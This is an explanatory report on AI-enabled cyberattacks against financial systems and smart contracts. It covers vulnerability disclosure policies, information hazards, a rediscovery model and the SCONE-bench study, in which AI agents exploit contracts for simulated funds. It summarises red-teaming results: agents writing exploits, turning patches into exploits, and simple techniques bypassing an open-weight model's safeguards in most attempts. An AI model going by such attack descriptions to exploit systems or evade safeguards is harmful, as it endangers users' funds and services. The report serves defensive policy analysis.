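# Governance of AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial systems and the disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities

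## Background: financial software, AI agents and vulnerability disclosure

AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial systems are attacks on banks, payment systems or cryptocurrencies in which an AI model does work that used to require a skilled person. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, are often the first to learn that a model can do this work. They learn it through red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker would. Red-teaming may produce a dangerous-capability finding, which is evidence that a model can do something harmful, such as exploit software without help. The company then has to decide whom to tell and how much to disclose, because keeping quiet leaves the software's owners exposed and publishing everything gives thieves the same information.

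The usual procedure for reporting a software flaw is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. This is difficult when the maker cannot be reached, as happened in October 2025 in a project of the research programme MATS and the AI company Anthropic. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human input, on simulated copies of 2,849 cryptocurrency programs with no known flaws. The agents found two zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. The researchers wrote to the developers of one program and got no answer, though an anonymous well-meaning hacker later rescued the money. They could find nobody to contact about the other program. Four days after the agent found that program's flaw, a real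 attacker found it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery, and took about $1,000.

### How a vulnerability becomes a theft or an outage

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or in a mathematical method that an attacker could use. Before it can be used in an attack, someone has to discover it and write an exploit, the working code that uses the weakness to cause harm. The attacker also needs to get into the target's network, and from there to the systems that matter, without setting off alarms. The result may be a fraudulent transfer, a ransom or a payment service that stops working. This sequence is simplified. Some intruders skip discovery and log in with a stolen password, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use, divides an attack into 14 kinds of activity.

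Much of this work suits AI agents. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), points out that each step of an attack produces logs, error messages or code that a model can read. The agent learns at once whether a step worked and can adjust the next one. Defenders can use the same feedback to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

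The clearest gains are in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pools about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill. On the combined results, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. On one of the benchmarks, it wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

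The evidence on discovery is less clear. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search for them had also risen sharply. In curl, heavily audited open-source software that developers had already checked with AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But in cryptocurrency programs, finding them may still be the hard part. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark's conclusion that discovery was the main bottleneck for agents, ahead of repairing a flaw or constructing the transactions to exploit it.

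Laboratory tests are least informative about whether an AI model could gain access to a bank's network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models through simulated corporate networks, but the simulations begin after the attacker has got in and include no active defenders. In *When machines attack*, another BIS publication, Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) stress that an attacker with a working exploit still has to pick a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection.

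Attackers' behaviour fits this picture, at least up to early 2026. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network. Over the year, the use of AI shifted towards work inside victims' systems. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may understate what more careful attackers do.

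Attacks of this kind have become cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These figures cover only the computing for an attempt, and a cheap model can process the same amount of text and fail. They also exclude the other expenses of stealing from a bank, such as obtaining accounts to receive the money. Attacks on cryptocurrency programs cost far less to attempt. Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 for each program an agent examined. Part of the difference arises because a successful exploit of many of these programs gives the attacker the money directly.

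### Banks and smart contracts as targets

A bank keeps much of its software private, so an outsider cannot download it and look for mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) count AI's limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor. This limitation may not last, as Xiao and colleagues expect agents to get better at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

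Banks also share cloud providers, operating systems and open-source components, so one flaw in a common component can expose many banks in the same week. Adrian and colleagues worry about this more than about any new type of attack. It is a form of systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm or supplier spreads through the financial system.

Banks also patch slowly, partly for good reason, since a hasty patch can bring down a payment system. The European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) lists the obstacles: rules on testing and approving changes, the need to keep services running, vendors who are slow to supply fixes, open-source projects without the capacity to keep up, and old systems designed with little thought to security.

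On the other hand, a bank has staff responsible for receiving warnings, and supervisors who can ask how they responded. A bank can also correct its ledger, so staff who spot a fraudulent transfer in time can often cancel or recall it. But money that has moved through several other banks is hard to recover, and correcting the ledger doesn't help customers who could not pay their bills during an outage.

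A smart contract is a program that holds and moves funds automatically on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Smart contracts underpin decentralised finance, in which people trade, borrow and lend cryptocurrencies without a bank. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 541 real thefts from such contracts. In 425 of them, or 79%, anyone could read the contract's source code. Only 153 of the contracts were designed to let a developer replace the code after launch. Developers of the rest could not have patched the flaw in place, even if they had learned of it. The dataset covers only contracts that were robbed, so the proportions may differ among contracts in general.

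Public code helps honest auditors as well, and an outsider can sometimes rescue funds before a thief takes them, as happened in October 2025. But once funds are stolen, there is usually no way to undo the theft. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that when an attacker drained about that amount from the cryptocurrency project Hydration in 2026, the project paused its network and offered the thief 10% to return the rest. The attacker had already moved part of the money to another blockchain. The famous exception is the theft from the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's users adopted new rules that rewrote the ledger, so *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) puts the thief's gain within the system at zero. That took agreement across a whole network, which the victim of an ordinary theft is unlikely to get.

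Hydration had someone who could pause it, but many contracts have no identifiable operator. A laboratory that finds a flaw in one of these contracts must either stay silent or warn users publicly, which also alerts thieves.

### Four things a laboratory can disclose

The most sensitive disclosure is a specific vulnerability, because it shows attackers where the weakness is. Whether publication does harm depends mainly on whether a fix exists and how many users have installed it. But the ESRB warns that AI models can work backwards from a released patch to the flaw it repairs, and then attack systems whose owners have not yet installed it. Crisanto and colleagues note that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic reported on them, which limited what the company could make public.

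Publishing a measurement of AI capability carries a different risk from disclosing a vulnerability, because it describes what a model can do but not where any flaw lies. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. An attacker cannot use this figure to break into a system, but it may persuade some that an attack is now worth trying. Supervisors need such figures to judge how quickly banks must respond.

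Outsiders struggle to check a measurement when the laboratory withholds the model, and the laboratory has a commercial interest in an impressive result. Critics accused Anthropic of playing up fear to draw attention to its products. Announcements can also affect share prices. Aldasoro and colleagues found that shares in several cybersecurity firms fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, apparently because investors feared that the firms' products would become obsolete.

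Laboratories also publish tools and benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test of smart-contract security that covers 117 vulnerabilities, released together with the software for running it. The vulnerabilities were old and already public, so the release revealed no new ones. The danger is that the software lets an agent attempt an attack, check whether funds moved and try again, which can be useful against contracts outside the test. Nobody can recall the software after release. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they published a similar benchmark. They argued that attackers already had strong financial reasons to build such tools themselves, and that defenders could use the published tool to test contracts before launch.

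That answer is more convincing if agents can repair flaws as well as they exploit them, but so far they do not seem able to. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent that did best at exploitation captured on average 43.7% of the original thief's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per attempt. When asked for a patch, the same agent stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, but it did so without breaking legitimate transactions in only 23.4% of cases. The two tasks used different sets of contracts, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the agent had more help with patching, because both tasks gave it the location of the flaw and the patching task added a record of the actual attack.

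Finally, a laboratory can disclose an incident, such as an accident during testing or a case of misuse by a customer. Much of the risk falls on the laboratory, which may face penalties, lawsuits or embarrassment, but a detailed account can also show attackers how investigators caught their predecessors. Staying silent, however, can deprive investigators of evidence. According to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*, two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 netted almost $600 million, and investigators thought it highly likely, given the sophistication of the attacks, that the thieves had used AI. If they had, the laboratory that made the model might have records that could confirm it.

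The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, usefully distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is voluntary, continuous and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The association warns that companies will share less if telling peers about a concern can trigger a duty to report. It has an obvious interest in making this argument because its members would have to do the reporting, but the incentive it describes is real.

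### Who the actors are

- AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models and choose between general release and restricted access, which means giving a model only to vetted users, usually defenders. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of this work as still largely voluntary.
- AI security institutes are government bodies that test models independently of their makers. Both the BIS and the ESRB draw on AISI's results.
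- Cyber agencies, among them the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warn organisations about threats and help them respond.
- Bank supervisors, such as Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, check that banks are sound. This includes their operational resilience: the ability to keep critical services running through disruption and to recover.
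- Central banks look after the stability of the financial system and often run its main payment systems. Some, including the European Central Bank, also supervise banks.
- International bodies coordinate the national ones. The Financial Stability Board does this across the financial system, and the Basel Committee sets standards for banks. The BIS and the IMF supply much of the analysis.
- The financial industry has its own body for exchanging warnings, FS-ISAC. In FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, it urges firms to fix known flaws aggressively, starting with their external systems.

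In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and capabilities of concern, including the ability to mount cyberattacks. By May 2026 the forum had piloted the arrangement among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot included no banks, and the forum was still exploring what to share with governments.

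## When publishing a finding helps defenders and when it helps attackers

AI laboratories are still working out what to tell banks and governments about the capabilities of their models, but when they find a flaw in software, they can follow an older procedure called coordinated disclosure. Its deadlines rest on assumptions about how fast software makers can fix a flaw and how soon somebody else will find it, and AI is changing both.

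### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder checks that the flaw is real and sends the software's maker a private report explaining how to reproduce it. For open-source software, the report goes to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maker or maintainers confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and release it as a patch, which users then have to install. The finder then publishes the technical details so others can check the fix and look for similar mistakes. If the maker doesn't answer the report, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team.

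Many finders also set a deadline, after which they publish even if no fix exists. There is a good economic argument for this. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a maker that chooses when to release the patch. The maker pays for the patch but suffers only part of the harm from attacks, so it typically takes longer than is best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes it to release the patch sooner. They also found that a longer period does not always lead to a better patch.

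Some experience at Google Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, fits this argument. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor's response time had improved by 40% over seven years, and that another had doubled the regularity of its security updates because of the disclosure deadline. The team chose these examples itself. It has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

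Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch and users then had 30 days to install it. If the vendor fixed a flaw on day 83, Project Zero published the details on day 113. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would instead publish 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. A fix on day 83 now leaves users a week to install it before the details are published. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

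Silvanovich argues that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw themselves, and that they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If so, the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides some support. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

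Anthropic announced a cut to its own disclosure timelines three days after Project Zero did. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same main reason, a rising rate of rediscovery. But Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Lee's result weakens the case for that delay, at least for open-source software, where the fix is public. The delay may still slow attackers who would copy a published explanation but wouldn't work one out from a patch.

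The two organisations also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That seems right, but a maintainer with a long queue has to decide what to fix first, and Anthropic's rule at least prioritises the worst flaws.

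OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it in several situations, for example if attackers are already using the flaw or the maker has been careless about fixing it. This leaves room for judgement, but it puts less pressure on a slow maker, who can't tell when OpenAI will publish.

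| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reports made in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | None |
| Later deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity; 45 days for the rest | None |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, under Google's general policy | 7 days | May publish without consent |
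| Wait between patch and full details | None beyond the deadline | 45 days, falling to 30 in January 2027 | Not fixed |
| Maker does not reply | Deadline still applies | Outside coordinator after 30 days, falling to 15 in January 2027 | May publish or tell third parties |

### The strain on maintainers

Shorter deadlines help only if somebody has time to write the fixes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws that its models found in open-source projects over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. The company had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The affected projects include the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, the kind of shared components banks depend on.

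The share of flaws patched is low partly because many reports were recent, but progress still looks slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 public fixes. Anthropic's higher figure may include fixes that maintainers released without a public notice. Garrity also found that Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to its public list since September, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

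Maintainers also have to deal with false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects may see a lower share of false alarms. But the 94.2% figure covers only the reports the outside firms reviewed, so it is a poor guide to the rest.

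The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. Vendors raised a similar worry with Project Zero, saying that some might give up on deadlines they could not meet, or fix flaws with deadlines before worse flaws without them. Silvanovich's team is therefore shortening its limit in stages.

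Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' workload by suggesting patches and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. Its new deadlines also exclude findings that no human has reviewed, which may make up a large part of the backlog. The company acknowledged in November that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

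### Who gains from a publication

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw has a fix and that publication will eventually do more good than harm. For findings that don't meet these assumptions, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) offers a more general framework. It defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and three of the forms it distinguishes matter here. Working exploit code is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. The general idea that an AI agent can rob a smart contract is an idea hazard, even without the details. Publicity can create an attention hazard by showing attackers which of many known facts are worth their time.

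Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they lack the skill to use the finding, or if they would soon have learned it anyway. The second argument was part of Xiao and colleagues' case for releasing their smart-contract benchmark. Defenders gain little if no good fix exists, or if spreading the fix is slow and expensive.

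Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, since a single patch can protect millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing AI research might help defenders less, because many misuses of AI, such as impersonating someone, exploit people and institutions, which nobody can patch. They concluded that AI researchers should not simply copy the norms of computer security.

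AI that finds software flaws falls somewhere in between. Defenders can run the same model on their own code and patch the flaws it finds, so publication can help them as it does in ordinary computer security. But patching those flaws doesn't make the model any less able to find others.

### An illustrative model of secrecy and rediscovery

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a laboratory can publish a flaw at once or keep it secret until a fix is ready. If it publishes, the product's maker hurries to fix the flaw, but users are exposed for the T_p months until the fix arrives. If it keeps the flaw secret, the fix takes longer, T_w months, but users are exposed only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw in that time.

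Let r be the rate of rediscovery per month. An attacker who finds the flaw after t months can use it for the remaining T_w − t months. Averaging over all the possible times of rediscovery, including the chance that it never happens, gives:

Expected exposure under secrecy = T_w − (1 − e^(−r·T_w)) / r

Suppose publishing a finding leaves systems exposed for one month (T_p = 1), while fixing the flaw in secret takes six months (T_w = 6). If attackers rediscover the flaw at a monthly rate of r = 0.05, the expected exposure under secrecy is about 0.8 months, so secrecy is better. At r = 0.3, it is about 3.2 months, so publishing is better. The two options are equal near r = 0.063, or roughly a 6% chance of rediscovery each month.

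Shortening the period of secrecy greatly reduces expected exposure, provided that the maker finishes the fix in time. When r is small, expected exposure is about r·T_w²/2, so halving the period cuts exposure to roughly a quarter. Even at r = 0.3, reducing secrecy from three months to one lowers expected exposure from about 1.0 month to 0.14. But if the laboratory publishes after one month and the fix still takes three, expected exposure is about 2.1 months, twice what it would have been with a three-month deadline. Early publication also does more harm to banks that patch slowly. If T_p is three months instead of one, the break-even rate in the original example rises to about 0.27.

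Most older estimates of rediscovery fall below the break-even point. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits in the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-day flaws within a year, or about 0.005 a month. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated a rate of 15% to 20% a year, which is still below 0.02 a month.

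Android was one exception. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of its flaws were rediscovered within 90 days. At a constant rate, that would be about 0.07 a month, which would narrowly favour publishing. But the share had risen only slightly by day 120, so a constant rate fits badly. Probably some flaws are easy and several people find them quickly, while the rest stay hidden for a long time.

Rediscovery appears to have become more common with AI, but the recent evidence doesn't give a rate to put in the model. In an April 2026 discussion on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Jacob Bachmeyer argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Clemens Lang replied that independent groups using such models were reporting the same flaws while they were still secret. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it receives 15 times as many duplicate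 reports as in 2023, though part of that increase may reflect a larger number of reports overall.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* also describes a prominent case from October 2026, in which the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. All these examples come from people who reported what they found. How often thieves find the same flaws matters most, but it is the hardest rate to observe because thieves don't report them.

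The model has other biases. It assumes that every rediscoverer is an attacker and that exposure to one attacker is as bad as exposure to all of them, which makes secrecy look worse than it is. But it also leaves out ways users can protect themselves after a warning, such as switching off the affected feature. Arora and colleagues found that such workarounds can justify a shorter period of secrecy.

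### Where the model fails

When nobody can patch a smart contract, publishing a flaw in it puts users' money at risk until they withdraw it or thieves take it. Secrecy may be no safer if the contract has no operator, because nobody is working on a fix while the laboratory waits. The best option may then be to rescue the funds privately, if the law allows it. OpenAI's policy permits publication when trying to notify the maker would be futile, but it has no special provision for funds that a thief could take at once.

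The model also does not cover findings about AI capabilities, because there is no patch to wait for. The benefit of publishing such a finding depends on how defenders respond to the warning, which is much harder to estimate than the time needed to write a patch.

Norms for this kind of publication are less developed. Borrowing from coordinated disclosure, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for AI developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for outside researchers, and a way to send each report to all the companies it might affect. Sharing reports this way matters more for AI than for ordinary software because the same weakness may exist in several companies' models.

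McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests under which developers would explain what they tested, how they ran the test and how the results informed their decisions. It covers chemical and biological risks, but the approach could also be applied to cyberattacks. A laboratory can describe its method in enough detail for outsiders to judge the result while keeping the most dangerous test material private.

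### How long a capability can stay out of attackers' hands

Keeping a capability secret is useful only until attackers have a model that can do the same thing. One way to estimate how long that will take is to look at open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers can't monitor private copies or withdraw a model after release, and users can often remove its safeguards.

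In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer such simulations.

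AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It also cautioned that open models might not match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. A test that AISI and its US counterpart published in July gave some reason to doubt that they would. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

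By September the gap looked smaller again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker. In an estimate from outside the company, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed the model six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined index.

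A laboratory should not count on four to seven months of secrecy. Attackers might bypass a closed model's safeguards, or a rival company might release a similar model much sooner. However, a model with the same average score won't necessarily find the same flaw. The rate of rediscovery is likely to rise suddenly when an open model catches up, partly because searching becomes cheaper. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model.

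*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that restricting access to Mythos no longer matters because open-weight models have progressed so much. That seems too strong, since restricting access gives defenders a head start of a few months, which is long enough to fix many serious flaws. But the head start is of little use for reported flaws that maintainers still haven't fixed when it ends.

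### Options between silence and full publication

A laboratory can name the affected product without describing the flaw, so that companies that build on the product can prepare for a patch. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a flaw in part of Apple's macOS, reported four days earlier, with a deadline in January. In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Schneier liked the pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that omits the flaw's severity could cause needless panic.

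Naming a product as large as macOS without describing the flaw gives attackers little help. Naming a smart contract may reveal almost as much as the full report, because an agent can search the whole program for about a dollar. Naming only the affected software is therefore much closer to full publication for decentralised finance than for a bank's software.

Publishing only a flaw's severity is safer. Anthropic's public list of its findings shows how serious each reported flaw is but leaves out the project's name until the disclosure period ends. Nobody can use such an entry to protect a particular system, but it helps outsiders track how many serious flaws are waiting for a fix.

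Another option is to publish everything after a delay. From December 2026, Google will automatically release reports that earned an outside researcher at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. It hopes researchers and AI agents will learn from them. Attackers can learn from them too, but patched systems should no longer have the reported flaw.

Telling selected defenders gives them time to act before the public knows. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up after the PHP case:

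1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix.
2. Affected organisations, such as hosting companies, get an early warning so that they can prepare.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators once the fix and the publication plan are settled.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

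Under the plan, the maintainers have the final say on who gets an early warning. They would weigh each organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. Each recipient would get only the details its job requires. Warning more organisations protects more systems but makes a leak more likely, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance the two.

Sharing findings with only a small group can also leave out people who need them. Anthropic at first required the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to Mythos, to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*,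 financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing because the programme excluded most of them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that by October Anthropic had a special tier for organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems, including those that transfer money between banks.

Finally, a laboratory can prove that it has a finding without revealing it. It runs a description of the finding through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a different text that matches. The laboratory publishes the string now and the description later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to confirm that the description has not changed. If the description is short or easy to guess, the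 laboratory should add random text before the calculation so that an attacker cannot discover the description by testing guesses.

Anthropic's list contained 7,349 of these commitments in early November. Before the company contacts a maintainer, an entry shows only the string and a date. Once it sends its report, the entry also shows the flaw's status, severity and discovery date. The project and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so the company can't publish thousands of doubtful findings and then remove the mistakes.

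A commitment could be useful for findings that may stay secret for a long time, such as the unpublished cryptographic findings of December 2026. But it only fixes the wording of a claim. It doesn't show that the claim is true, and outsiders can't test the claim until they see the description. Anthropic takes the dates on its list from its own records and notes that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or posted the string, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs a saved copy of the list from that day.

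## SCONE-bench: publishing what AI agents could steal from smart contracts

The October 2025 scan that found two flaws in live cryptocurrency programs was part of a larger study, which Xiao and colleagues published that December. The study centred on SCONE-bench, a benchmark that measures how much money an AI agent can steal from smart contracts. The researchers published their results with working exploit code for both flaws, and Anthropic later released the test cases and the software for running them.

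### How the test worked

The researchers started from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past thefts. To keep only thefts that depended on a flaw in the code, they had three AI models judge each case and dropped those that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. A person decided the cases where the models disagreed. That left 405 contracts on three blockchains (Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base), all robbed between 2020 and 2025.

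For each contract, the software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, so the agent's actions don't affect the real one. The agent gets the contract's source code, its balances and programming tools, and has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write an exploit. It also starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. Few thieves could raise that much, although some crypto services lend very large sums for a single transaction. An attempt succeeds if the exploit increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units, a threshold that excludes trivial trading gains.

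Most cyber benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model solves. Xiao and colleagues preferred to count the money taken, because a success rate ignores the size of each theft. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking more of the places where the same flaw applied. The researchers also thought that policymakers would find a dollar figure more useful than a percentage.

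Estimating the financial damage from a flaw in ordinary software takes a lot of guesswork about who uses the program and what a breach would cost them. A smart contract holds its money directly, so the researchers could count what the agent took and convert it to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

### What the agents took in simulation

Ten models tried to exploit each of the 405 contracts up to eight times. At least one model produced a working exploit for 207 contracts (51%), and the simulated thefts totaled $550.1 million. This is the study's largest figure but its weakest evidence, because many of the real thefts were public before the models were trained, and the models may have read about them.

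A better test uses the 34 contracts that thieves robbed after March 2025, when most of the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 had more recent training data, so it was tested only on the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June, and it exploited 13 of them for $3.7 million. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) gave the joint figures as 17 contracts and $4.5 million, so the researchers seem to have revised them slightly since publication.

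Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million. That leaves about $370,000 for the other 17, or roughly $22,000 each.

This concentration matters most for the study's claim that the money models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months. Over a year, the total rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920, while the share of contracts exploited rose from 2% to 56%, a factor of 28. The total grew so much faster partly because the newer models exploited a couple of contracts that happened to hold a lot of money. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was. With a different set of contracts, the doubling time could have been quite different.

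The agents also had an advantage no thief has, because every target was known to be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't work out a thief's profit from such a list, since a thief would spend most of the budget on contracts with nothing to steal.

They also wrote that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain thefts on their own. At most, this is true of the kind of theft in their sample, because SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that depend on stolen keys. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's new cybersecurity push has a lesson for crypto* cites figures from TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, that attribute $350 million of the $2.87 billion stolen in 2025, or 12.1%, to code exploits. About $2.2 billion was stolen through compromised keys, wallets and other infrastructure.

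### The economics of scanning live contracts

To estimate profit, the researchers needed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. From the 9.4 million contracts launched on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025, they kept only tokens that had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. This left 2,849 contracts. On 3 October they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once on each contract, in simulation. Both agents found the two new flaws. The costs below are for GPT-5, which was cheaper.

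| | GPT-5's scan |
|---|---|
| Contracts examined | 2,849 |
| Average cost of a run | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| New flaws found | 2 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

A scan of this kind is profitable if p × V is greater than c, where p is the share of contracts in which the agent finds a usable flaw, V is the average amount it can take from each of those contracts, and c is the cost of running the agent on one contract. In this scan, the agent found usable flaws in 2 of 2,849 contracts, or about 0.07%, so V had to exceed $1,738. V was slightly higher, and the whole scan made a profit of $218.

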